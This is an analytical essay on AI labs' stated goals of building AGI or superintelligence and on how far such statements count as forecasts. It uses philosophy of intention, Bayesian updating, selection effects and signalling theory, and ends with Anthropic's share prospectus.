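# AI Labs' Stated Aim of Building General Intelligence, and Its Weight as a Forecast

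## What do the labs say they are trying to build?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Several of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, say they are trying to build one or the other. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has had AGI in its mission since 2018. Google DeepMind says its ambition dates to 2010, and companies such as Meta, xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek have since announced similar aims.

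When the people who know most about the technology, and have the most money to spend on it, say they are building AGI, it is natural to infer that AGI is probably on its way. Whether that inference is a good one depends a lot on what the companies have actually said, and their wording differs from one company to the next and has changed a good deal over the years.

### From a fringe term to a corporate purpose

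The phrase "artificial general intelligence" is older than any of these projects. In a 1997 article, the physicist Mark Gubrud used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could be used in industry or the military wherever human intelligence would otherwise be needed (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). The researchers who later popularized the term had never heard of Gubrud's article.

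The term "artificial general intelligence" reached the labs through a book title. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a collection on approaches to human-level AI under the working title "Real AI". That title was sure to annoy researchers whose work the book left out, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he didn't love the term. The obvious alternative, "strong AI", made existing systems sound weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines can have minds.

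Goertzel and Pennachin, the editors, also set AGI work apart as "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". So from the beginning, the term AGI referred more to a goal, and a fairly near-term one, than to any particular technology.

Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that if you talked about building thinking machines in the 1990s, "people thought you were a nutcase". The first AGI workshop met in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and the first full conference in Memphis in 2008. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Goertzel says he discovered at the workshop how many AI researchers privately had such projects and kept quiet to protect their reputations. He also says that a main goal of building a community was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators.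 A fellow organiser had tried investors first, had difficulty, and decided that AGI needed a higher profile before anyone would fund it.

In 2010, Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to pursue the idea commercially. Google DeepMind still describes the company's starting point as an interdisciplinary approach to "building general AI systems". Hassabis later said that part of the agreement when Google bought DeepMind was that the team would continue researching general AI. The quotation appears in *Who's Involved?*, a list of companies with these aims by Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building such AI.

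OpenAI's founding announcement (2015) does not contain the term "AGI". The founders wrote about advancing "digital intelligence" and about "human-level AI", and they said it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. The usual account is slightly different. Goldman writes that the founders set out in 2015 with an explicit AGI mission, and so does The Enlightened Spectator in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a newsletter report on how OpenAI has used the term.

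OpenAI brought AGI into its stated aims with its April 2018 charter, which defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. It also committed, cautiously, to try to build AGI itself: "We will attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". OpenAI added that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so, and that the timeline remained uncertain.

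Much of this caution soon disappeared. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) said that OpenAI's mission was now to develop such systems. OpenAI's own language also became more definite. A later company page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, replaces the attempt with "We are building safe and beneficial AGI" and now defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In between, the company had taken on investors. Brockman and Sutskever's *The OpenAI Mission*, which announced a new legal structure meant to raise more capital, argued that progress in deep learning made it reasonable to start taking AGI seriously, but conceded that it was hard to know how far away AGI was.

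### The aims, company by company

In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, restated the company's mission in nearly its original form. Other companies use different words, and two of them need explaining before a comparison makes sense.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, mostly avoids the term "AGI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, that he dislikes the term because it is imprecise and has picked up too much science fiction and hype. He says "powerful AI" instead, meaning roughly a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can carry out long tasks unaided. Ben Mann, another of Anthropic's founders, prefers "transformative AI". *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes his test for it, in which an AI agent does a job without revealing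 that it is an AI and passes if the employer ends up hiring it. Mann would say transformative AI has arrived once agents can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

Neither phrase appears in Anthropic's legal purpose. The company is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, that benefit is the responsible development of "advanced AI". Anthropic could satisfy this purpose with the models it already has or with a superintelligence, so the clause is very weak evidence about which to expect. Aguirre counts Anthropic among the companies that intend to build AGI, but concedes that Amodei had not explicitly said he wanted to build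 it.

Microsoft's stated aim goes beyond AGI. Suleyman, who went on from DeepMind to lead AI at Microsoft, has described AGI as commonly understood to be "the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks". He has set Microsoft the aim of building "humanist superintelligence", roughly a superintelligence that stays in the service of people.

| Company | Stated aim, in the company's or its leader's words | Date | Source |
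|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" | June 2026; near-identical since 2018 | Altman and Pachocki |
| Google DeepMind | "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Home page, 2026 | Google DeepMind |
| Anthropic | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | October 2026 | Anthropic |
| Microsoft | "humanist superintelligence" | 2025 | Fletcher and Khan |
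| Meta | "to build general intelligence, open source it responsibly, and make it widely available" | By early 2025 | Aguirre |
| xAI | "to build a good AGI" | By early 2025 | Aguirre |
| Safe Superintelligence | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | By early 2025 | Aguirre |
| DeepSeek | "explore the essence of AGI" | By early 2025 | Aguirre |
| Alibaba | Its methods "will propel us closer to achieving AGI" | By early 2025 | Aguirre |

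The quotations in the last five rows come second-hand from Aguirre. He gives no dates for them, but the models listed beside them, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, date from early 2025.

The statements also vary a lot in strength. Meta, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, say outright that they intend to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, wants to explore the essence of AGI, which doesn't require building it. Alibaba's statement describes only the direction it is heading in. Google DeepMind's slogan would suit a company with no interest in AGI, although its staff often write about building it. "All the big labs say they are building AGI" therefore fairly summarizes the industry's mood but overstates what some of the companies have committed to.

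### What would count as AGI

Even if every company in the table meant to build AGI, they would not all mean the same thing by it. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, defines AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people, rather than match them, at most paid work, much of which is physical. A model that could do any desk job as well as a person but could not repair a boiler would be AGI by Google DeepMind's definition. Whether it met OpenAI's would depend on how you count paid work across the economy. The version Suleyman describes is stricter than either because it covers all tasks.

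Fletcher and Khan point out that the human in each of these definitions could be the best person at a task, an average person or someone picked at random. Peter Voss, who helped popularise the term with Goertzel and Legg, tied it to whatever "a competent human" can do, and Goldman notes that other researchers have since raised the standard to expert level at everything. These choices could easily shift an expected arrival date by years.

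Another problem is that generality is separate from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. Musser writes that the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them to do almost anything. People who care mainly about the "general" in AGI will therefore put its arrival much earlier than people who care about matching experts.

### Aims, targets, forecasts and claims of arrival

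People also run together four sorts of statement that deserve quite different treatment as evidence.

- An aim is a statement of what an organisation is trying to do, with no date or probability: Safe Superintelligence's "one goal and one product", for example.
- A target is an aim with a date attached, as when Pachocki presented OpenAI's plan for an AI system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026, which The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported.
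- A forecast is a statement of how likely a defined event is by a given date, and Altman and Pachocki came close to one when they gave their "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research.
- A claim of arrival is a statement that the aim has already been reached, such as the remark to Musser by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that "We got AGI when we started to have language".

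Unlike a forecast, an aim cannot turn out false, though it can be insincere. A company can miss a target without having misjudged anything, because managers often set targets they only half expect to hit. A forecast can be scored against events if the forecaster names the event and gives it a probability, but lab leaders rarely do both. Even Altman and Pachocki's sentence uses "may" instead of a probability. Dragan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AGI "could be here within the coming years", and it is hard to think of an outcome that would prove them wrong.

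Statements also change from one category to another. OpenAI originally set a target of a fully autonomous AI researcher for early 2028. By June 2026 it had kept the date but was stating a belief instead of a target, and it described AI systems working "in tandem with our own researchers" instead of a fully autonomous researcher. The shared date makes it easy to mistake the two statements for the same prediction.

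Some well-known remarks fit none of the four. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He was claiming know-how and gave no date, and as The Enlightened Spectator observes, he did not specify which traditional understanding he meant. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it suggested, in Musser's paraphrase, that AGI may have arrived or become imminent, which combines a claim of arrival with a forecast.

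### The move away from "AGI"

In 2024 people in the industry used the term "AGI" constantly. OpenAI's head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas", Goldman recalls. But that July OpenAI shared with journalists a five-step scale of progress that did not include AGI as a step. The steps were chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. In an interview the following January, Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said you could find people who would apply it to any of the five. A day later he published the blog post in which he claimed to know how to build AGI and wrote that OpenAI was turning its attention to superintelligence.

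The retreat from talk of AGI became widespread in the summer of 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many of the people who had been waiting for it. Altman now called AGI "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, had said in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Market analysts told Goldman the change was healthy. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, thought it was a way to avoid regulation while building the same thing.

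The Enlightened Spectator gives two explanations for OpenAI's changing definitions of AGI, a charitable one that the company's understanding improved and a suspicious one that vagueness suited it, and does not choose between them. The public record probably cannot settle the question. Either way, there is little sign that OpenAI lowered its ambitions when it grew tired of the term, since it began talking about superintelligence instead.

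OpenAI's language had changed considerably by 2026. Its short 2018 charter uses "AGI" twelve times. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a longer statement from April, uses it twice and refers instead to superintelligence and "truly general AI". Two months later, Altman and Pachocki listed three current goals for the company: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. The last goal presents AGI as something like a product to be distributed to customers.

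The automated researcher is the more important change. It is part of the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train better AI systems with little human work. OpenAI now publishes reports on its progress towards RSI, as it calls this, including figures on how heavily its own researchers use coding agents. This makes the company's claims easier to judge, because outsiders can debate what share of a lab's research AI systems are doing, and could check it with enough access, whereas people have never agreed on how to check for AGI.

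Google DeepMind still uses the term AGI. In September 2026 it launched the DeepMind Institute, which Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, describes as a forum for its own and outside researchers. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, the accompanying message was that AGI is close. 이 (2026), in *구글 딥마인드 수장 “AI 선두권 복귀”…AGI 개발 속도*, reported that the company said at the end of November it would speed up AGI development. But the term's meaning has been drifting. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean what he would call superintelligence.

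## When is a statement of intent evidence that the thing will happen?

People routinely predict what others will do from their stated intentions, and they are usually justified in doing so. In *Uncertainty and Intention*, Lennertz (2023) imagines that your roommate tells you you're out of eggs and you answer, "I will go to the store today." Your roommate can then reasonably expect you to get eggs. On Lennertz's account, your roommate infers that you believe you will go, wonders why you believe it, notices that you want eggs and that going seems to be under your control, and concludes that you intend to go.

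Someone who says they are going to the store will probably go, because almost anyone who intends to go can get there. Hardly anyone doubts that OpenAI would like to build AGI, but people do doubt whether it can.

### Deciding and predicting

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) opens by distinguishing between expressing an intention and predicting what will happen. One of her examples, "I am going to fail this exam", could be either. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, explains that we can tell which it is by asking the student why. A student who is predicting will offer evidence, such as having failed every other exam in the class, while one who intends to fail will offer a reason for wanting to, such as annoying their parents.

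You can also ask why OpenAI is going to build AGI. The reason given in its charter is that AGI should benefit everyone, which explains why OpenAI wants to build it but isn't evidence that it will succeed. Brockman and Sutskever's remark that progress in deep learning made AGI worth taking seriously is evidence, but it would be equally strong evidence if it came from someone with no plans to build AGI.

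Anscombe also compares a man's shopping list with the list a detective makes while following him around the shop. *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), an encyclopedia entry by Thompson, explains that if the list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper corrects the basket. When the shopper comes home without something on his list, Anscombe says, "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, 2009). On this view, a lab that never builds AGI will have failed to do something, which is different from having misjudged the odds. Outsiders are in the detective's position, because they want to know what the lab will actually build.

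On the account Paul Grice gave in his 1971 lecture *Intention and Uncertainty*, an aim carries some forecast, because someone who intends to do a thing believes, or at least accepts, that they will do it. He pointed out that it is peculiar to say "I intend to do A, but I might not do it". But he also thought that this belief needs support like any other. He argued that if deciding to do something were enough to justify believing you will do it, a decision would be "a case of licensed wishful thinking". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grice's solution was that people infer what they will do from the condition of their will together with premises about their own abilities.

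Grice's two premises are a useful guide for outsiders too. A sincere mission statement is decent evidence about a company's will but poor evidence about its ability, and people disagree about the ability when it comes to AGI.

Other philosophers deny that intending to do something requires believing that you will do it. Donald Davidson described a man who tries to make ten carbon copies at once as he writes, and who may be making them intentionally without knowing whether he is succeeding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of someone who intends to mail the bills on the way to work but, being forgetful, doesn't believe it will happen. If these are real cases of intention, a lab could sincerely aim at AGI while thinking it will probably fail.

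One reply is that such people only intend to try. OpenAI's 2018 charter took roughly this position, saying the company would "attempt" to build AGI. The later wording, "We are building safe and beneficial AGI", doesn't imply success either, though it sounds far more definite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "I am crossing the road" can be true even if a car hits the speaker a moment after they step off the curb.

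In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), the philosopher Berislav Marušić asks how you can sincerely promise to do something when the evidence suggests you may well not do it. In an interview, Marshall's *Evidence, agency and bad faith*, he explains that your promise seems insincere if you believe the evidence, but you seem irrational if you believe you will succeed. He thinks promising only to try doesn't solve the problem, since "I promise to try to be faithful to you" sounds hollow. He argues that when an action is up to you, you may settle whether you will do it by asking whether it is worth doing, and you may then rationally believe that you will, even against the evidence. The odds of failure still matter because they indicate how hard you will have to work.

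In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler illustrate this with a marathon that assigns starting places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of getting a place and, if you get one and nothing else prevents you, an 80% chance of running. A bookie would offer the same odds on each, but you can't treat them alike, because you can decide to run but not to win the lottery. So you might sensibly say, "I'll run if I get a place," while the bookie multiplies 0.8 by 0.8 and puts the chance that you run at no more than 64%. Neither of you is mistaken, because you are deciding what to do and the bookie is pricing a bet.

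Vavova (2018), in *From Outside of Ethics*, a review of Marušić's book, disputes that the runner may set the odds aside. Vavova considers someone who has kept only about 30% of their exercise resolutions, and argues that facing such a record is a way of taking your own agency seriously, since it lets you plan around your weaknesses. A gambler who refuses to think about the chance of relapse may see no need to pay for a ban from the casinos. The bookie should still follow the evidence, whoever is right about the runner.

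AGI also looks more like the lottery than the race. A lab's leaders can decide to hire, spend and keep going after setbacks, but they can't decide that their methods will produce general intelligence, or that they will do so by 2030. Even Marušić, whose view is about as generous to confident speakers as any in the literature, thinks people can commit themselves only to what is up to them. A chief executive may have good reasons to tell the staff "we will build this", but an outsider has no such reasons to adopt the same confidence.

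Resolve is still some evidence that an agent will do what it intends. Marušić and Schwenkler observe in *Intending is Believing* that an agent who has decided on something important can respond to evidence of difficulty by looking for ways around it, whereas someone only predicting the outcome would lower their estimate. A good bookie would therefore want to know how determined a runner is. Labs' resolve is likewise one reason to give their statements some weight, though it doesn't settle how much.

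### Putting a number on it

Bayes' rule gives the answer in principle. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds you gave AGI before hearing the statement, and the posterior odds are the odds you should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the lab would make the statement if AGI is coming, divided by the probability that the lab would make it if AGI is not coming.

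Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that someone will build AGI by 2035, and you then read that a leading lab aims to build it. If you think the lab would announce this aim 99% of the time in worlds where AGI arrives by 2035 and 90% of the time in worlds where it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.1. Your odds go from 0.25 to 0.275, and your probability goes from 20% to about 22%. If those figures are instead 90% and 30%, the ratio is 3, your odds go to 0.75, and your probability rises to about 43%.

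| Prior | After a ratio of 1.1 | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 22% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 52% | 75% | 91% |

A lab's stated aim of building AGI is strong evidence that it will succeed only if labs that were going to fail would say something different. There is good reason to think they would say much the same thing. DeepMind's founders took up general AI in 2010, when nobody had a system that could hold a conversation. OpenAI put AGI in its mission in 2018 while calling the timeline uncertain, and its mission in June 2026 was nearly identical. AI changed enormously in those eight years, so the wording of the mission can't have depended on how close AGI was.

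The ratio is even less helpful for predicting which lab will succeed. If ten companies announce the same aim and one eventually achieves it, the announcements couldn't have helped anyone identify it in advance.

If a lab would announce the aim 99% of the time when AGI is coming and 90% of the time when it isn't, it would stay silent 1% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. Silence would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and would cut a 20% probability of AGI to about 2%. These figures are made up, but when everyone expects a company to state an aim, its silence is much stronger evidence than its statement. A leading lab that gave up on general intelligence because it no longer thought the goal was reachable would tell outsiders a lot more than its mission statement did. The labs' retreat from the word "AGI" in 2025 isn't evidence of this kind, since OpenAI, for one,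 just moved on to superintelligence.

### Somebody has to try

The labs' aim still matters to the forecast, because something as complicated as a particle accelerator hardly ever gets built unless many capable people set out to make it, raise the money and work on it for years. If nobody were trying to build AGI, the chance of getting it soon would be tiny. Several of the richest and most technically capable organisations in the world are trying, which almost certainly raises that chance.

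This argument is right, and a simple example shows how strong it can be. Suppose someone in the 1990s, when, as Goertzel recalled, people who talked about building thinking machines seemed like nutcases, thinks there is a 40% chance that a well-funded group will make a serious attempt by some date, and a 50% chance of success if one does. Ignoring the possibility of AGI without such an attempt, the overall probability is 20%. If this person then learns that a serious attempt is under way, the probability rises to 50%, the same change a likelihood ratio of 4 would produce, and it would be a bad mistake to ignore the news and stay at 20%.

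But you can make this update only once. If you gave a serious attempt a probability of *t*, learning of one divides your probability of AGI by *t*. A 20% chance of AGI becomes 50% if *t* was 40%, but only 22% if *t* was 90%. Anyone who follows AI in 2026 already knows that the labs are trying, so their *t* is practically 1. Their estimate of when AGI will arrive already assumes that people are working on it, and another mission statement should barely change it.

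Companies' heavy spending on AGI and their stated goal of building it are evidence of the same attempt. If you already think AGI is fairly likely because of the spending, and become more confident when you read the stated goal, you are counting that attempt twice. The spending is better evidence, because it would be more expensive to fake than a statement.

### What insiders know

A more promising argument for listening to the labs is that their researchers know things outsiders don't, because they see the results of training runs and use new models first. Most people reasonably take a surgeon's word about an operation. Vavova points out that when you can't check an expert's answer yourself, you can still check whether the expert is honest and competent. On this argument, if the people who know the technology best are confident, outsiders should be more confident too.

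A lab's public statement conveys its private knowledge only if the lab would have said something different had its results been different. Suppose a lab runs an experiment that has a 60% chance of a good result if AGI is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. A good result is three times as likely if AGI is coming, so an outsider who saw one could raise their probability of AGI from 20% to 43%. But the outsider sees only the lab's public statement. If the lab restates its aim every time the results are good and 90% of the time when they are bad, the outsider has a 96% chance of hearing it if AGI is coming and a 92% chance if it isn't. That ratio is only about 1.04, so hearing the statement raises the outsider's probability from 20% to roughly 21%. If the lab instead went quiet after half of its bad results, the statement would raise it only to 25%.

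So the argument from inside knowledge is much stronger for forecasts than for aims. A forecast like Altman and Pachocki's "internal belief" about what AI systems may be doing by March 2028 ought to change when the results do. OpenAI has since softened its earlier target for an automated researcher. Outsiders can't tell whether private results prompted the change, but it could reflect something OpenAI learned. It is hard to say the same of OpenAI's mission, which has barely changed since 2018.

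How far ahead insiders can see also matters. A researcher who has used next year's model knows a great deal about next year, but probably has a much smaller advantage over a well-read outsider in predicting whether labs will overcome the remaining obstacles to AGI within ten years.

### Optimists start the companies

Nothing so far assumes that the labs exaggerate. Even if everyone involved were completely honest, there would still be a problem, because the people who found AGI companies are not a random sample of the people who understand AI.

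Suppose a thousand equally able researchers each estimate the chance of building AGI within twenty years. Their shared evidence supports 10%, but individual errors spread their estimates around that figure. Only those whose estimates exceed 50% think it worth quitting their jobs to start a company. The public then hears from a few founders who all sincerely believe that AGI is more likely than not. If the evidence had supported 30%, there would have been more founders, but they would have sounded much the same. Knowing how many of the thousand were convinced would help outsiders tell the two cases apart, but they rarely know that.

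Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, describe a closely related effect in business decisions. If you estimate the value of several options and pick the one that looks best, you should expect it to turn out worse than you estimated, even if your estimates are unbiased, because some of its lead probably comes from an error in its favor. If three projects are all truly worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate will average 0.85. With ten such projects it will average about 1.5, and with a hundred about 2.5. Smith and Winkler considered one person choosing among projects, but the same statistics apply here, where the selection happens across many people who each estimate the value of a similar project.

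*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published a similar paper a year after theirs, describes their remedy, hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This means moving each estimate towards the average for projects of its kind, and moving it further when the estimates are less reliable. If the true values of such projects vary about as much as the errors in estimating them, each estimate moves about halfway to the average. An outsider can adjust a founder's confidence in the same way if there is some record of how similar projects turned out.

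The effect of selection isn't always this large. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting some of their earlier figures, confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. If one option really is much better than the rest, it is usually chosen on merit. Something similar could be true of the founders. The people who were excited about general AI in 2010 may have been excited because they understood neural networks better than their critics did, and progress since then gives that idea some support. The founders' optimism would then partly reflect insight, but it would be hard to tell how much from the optimism alone.

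Selection weakens the argument from inside knowledge most, because it continues after the company is founded. People who think AGI is near are keener to work at an AGI lab, and those who lose faith are more likely to leave, so a poll of the staff would overrepresent people who expect AGI soon. Selection weakens the argument that somebody has to try less, since even deluded people can make a real attempt. But if optimists will start AGI companies whatever the odds, the existence of those companies isn't much evidence that the odds are good.

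### Nine statements or one?

People are often persuaded by the number of labs that state the same aim. They reason that one founder might be a crank, but the nine companies compared earlier can't all be run by cranks.

If their statements were independent, this would be a strong argument, because you could multiply the likelihood ratios. Suppose, generously, that all nine had clearly stated the aim. If each statement had a ratio of 1.1, the combined ratio would be about 2.4, which would raise a 20% probability to 37%. If each had a ratio of 3, the probability would rise to more than 99.9%, which is so high that some part of the calculation must be wrong.

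The labs' statements aren't independent. Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence each have a founder who was earlier at OpenAI, and the head of AI at Microsoft co-founded DeepMind. Researchers move between the labs, read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks. If they have all misread the evidence, they have probably misread it in the same way. A standard formula for averages illustrates the effect: *n* estimates whose errors have a correlation of *r* are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With nine labs and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to 1.2. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it would have to be quite low for the nine labs' statements to be worth close to nine independent ones.

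The labs' private results are probably the most independent part of what they know, since each lab sees its own experiments first. If several labs separately changed their forecasts after seeing new results, that would deserve more attention than any number of similar mission statements.

Correlation between the labs' chances of success also weakens the argument from trying. Suppose each of the nine labs has a 10% chance of building AGI by some date. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 61%. If they all relied on the same basic method, and it worked by that date either for all of them or for none, the probability would be only about 10%. The real figure lies somewhere in between. A lab can fail for its own reasons, such as running out of money or managing its research badly, while a rival may well succeed. But most of the labs train large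 neural networks in broadly similar ways, so if that approach falls short, it will probably fall short for all of them.

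## What do the labs gain by announcing the aim, and does announcing it help to bring it about?

A lab that announces it is building AGI gets benefits such as money, staff and a hearing in government long before anyone finds out whether it can succeed. So a lab that will fail has almost as much reason to announce the aim as one that will succeed.

But the money and the staff also make AGI more likely. An announcement could therefore be very weak evidence that AGI is coming and still help to bring it about.

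### What an announcement buys

Money is the most obvious gain, and Safe Superintelligence is probably the clearest example. Reuters reported in September 2024 that the company had raised $1 billion with about ten employees. It had no product, so investors were paying for the founders' reputations and the aim. Anthropic has raised far more, $141.1 billion according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the company's finances (Parekh, 2026). But its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of a year earlier, so it is hard to say how much of that money its ambitions attracted.

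The aim also attracts recruits. White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, quotes a commentator who thinks OpenAI lost a lot of talented people to Anthropic because ChatGPT had turned OpenAI from a research lab into a consumer company. Anthropic, in the commentator's view, "gets to sell to researchers the creation of a machine god" and lets them be seen as people who take the dangers seriously. This is an outsider's explanation, and pay presumably mattered too. Still, the best researchers can get a large salary almost anywhere, so a grand purpose may well decide where they go.

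Regulators pay more attention to a company that says it is about to change the world. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models. Senators don't usually seek that kind of advice from a company with one popular app. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic also planned to talk to lawmakers over the following months about a report it had just published on recursive self-improvement.

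The word "AGI" has even had contractual value. OpenAI's licence to Microsoft, its largest backer at the time, did not cover AGI, so the definition affected how long Microsoft could use OpenAI's newest technology. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites reporting that the two companies had privately agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That test is very different from the definition in OpenAI's charter, and it shows how much a company's position relative to its partners and rivals can depend on what it says it is building.

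The labs may still be sincere, since people can believe something they also benefit from saying. But outsiders need some way to tell which statements a lab would make whether or not it believed them.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing if it is false. The standard model comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which shows that cheap talk can convey information, but less of it as the speaker's interests diverge from the listener's.

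In the simplest version, one person knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose the number measures how promising a lab's private results are. The lab can send an investor any message for free, and the investor then decides how much to believe in the lab, on the same scale. The investor wants that belief to match the true number, while the lab wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, *b*.

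If *b* is zero, the lab reports its exact result and the investor believes it. If *b* is 0.2, the investor can't rely on exact reports. A lab with results of 0.5 would report 0.7, the investor would learn to subtract 0.2, the lab would start reporting 0.9, and before long the investor could learn nothing from the numbers.

The lab can still credibly send a cruder message. When *b* is 0.2, it can tell the investor that its results are "poor" or "good", with the line between the two at 0.1. A lab exactly on that line should have no reason to prefer either message. It would like the investor's belief to be 0.3. If it says "poor", the investor settles on 0.05, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.1, and if it says "good", the investor settles on 0.55, the middle of the range from 0.1 to 1. Both miss by 0.25. In general the line falls at ½ − 2*b*, so once *b* reaches a quarter, there is no line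 left and the investor should ignore the lab's message.

An investor who hears "good" in this example learns only that the results are not in the bottom tenth. Investors seem to learn similarly little from mission statements.

The model leaves out some things that help the listener. Labs speak many times, so they can lose their reputation for honesty, and they speak to several audiences at once. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons's *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) showed that speaking publicly can keep a speaker honest when an exaggeration that pleases one audience hurts the speaker with another. If a lab publicly tells investors it is close to superintelligence, regulators hear it too. This is some reason to trust labs' public statements more than their private pitches, though a weak one if the lab wants the regulators' attention anyway.

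### Costly signals

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how a speaker can be believed when anyone could make the same claim. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able worker is worth 1, but employers can't see which is which. A unit of education costs the less able worker 1 and the able worker only ½, because studying comes more easily to them. Employers offer 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. Getting 1.5 units would raise either worker's wage by 1, but it would cost the less able worker 1.5 and the able worker 0.75, so only the able worker does it. Employers can then tell the two apart, even if the education taught nothing useful.

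Expense alone would not achieve this. If education cost both workers ½ a unit, both would get it and employers couldn't tell them apart. The signal works only because it costs a bluffer more. So we should ask of anything a lab does whether a lab that didn't believe in AGI would have done it too.

| What the lab does | What it risks if it doesn't believe what it is conveying | What outsiders can infer |
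|---|---|---|
| Gives an interview or publishes a mission | Almost nothing | Very little |
| Makes a dated forecast | Some reputation, after the date has passed | A little, and more if the forecaster has a good record |
| Makes a statement in a share prospectus | Lawsuits | That its leaders are probably sincere |
| Buys computing power and spends it on research | Billions of dollars, much of it other people's | That it expects better AI to pay, with or without AGI |
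| Delays or withholds a profitable model | Sales, and its lead over rivals | That it thinks the model may be dangerous |

This ranking is approximate. A vague sentence in a prospectus is weaker evidence than a precise forecast from someone with a good record, and a six-week delay may cost less than a bad contract.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus of October 26, 2026 is a good test of how a lab talks when it can be held liable for what it says. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), on a form called an S-1, and investors can sue over false statements in it.

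The document contains plenty of optimism. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that abundant AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", and do so more than electricity or the internet did. Anthropic adds that cures for major diseases could come within reach if people manage the technology well.

The most important part for AGI is what Anthropic calls "closing the loop", the point at which AI agents can build and train better models themselves. A timeline in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June report that Axios had covered, gives no specific date for this stage, only "20XX?". But in a close reading titled *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, concludes that closing the loop is now the core of Anthropic's business plan. On this reading, Anthropic also tells investors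 that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop.

That is a much more definite ambition than the "advanced AI" in Anthropic's legal purpose, but it isn't a forecast. If a company believes that the first lab to close the loop will beat everyone else, it has a reason to try even when it thinks the odds are poor.

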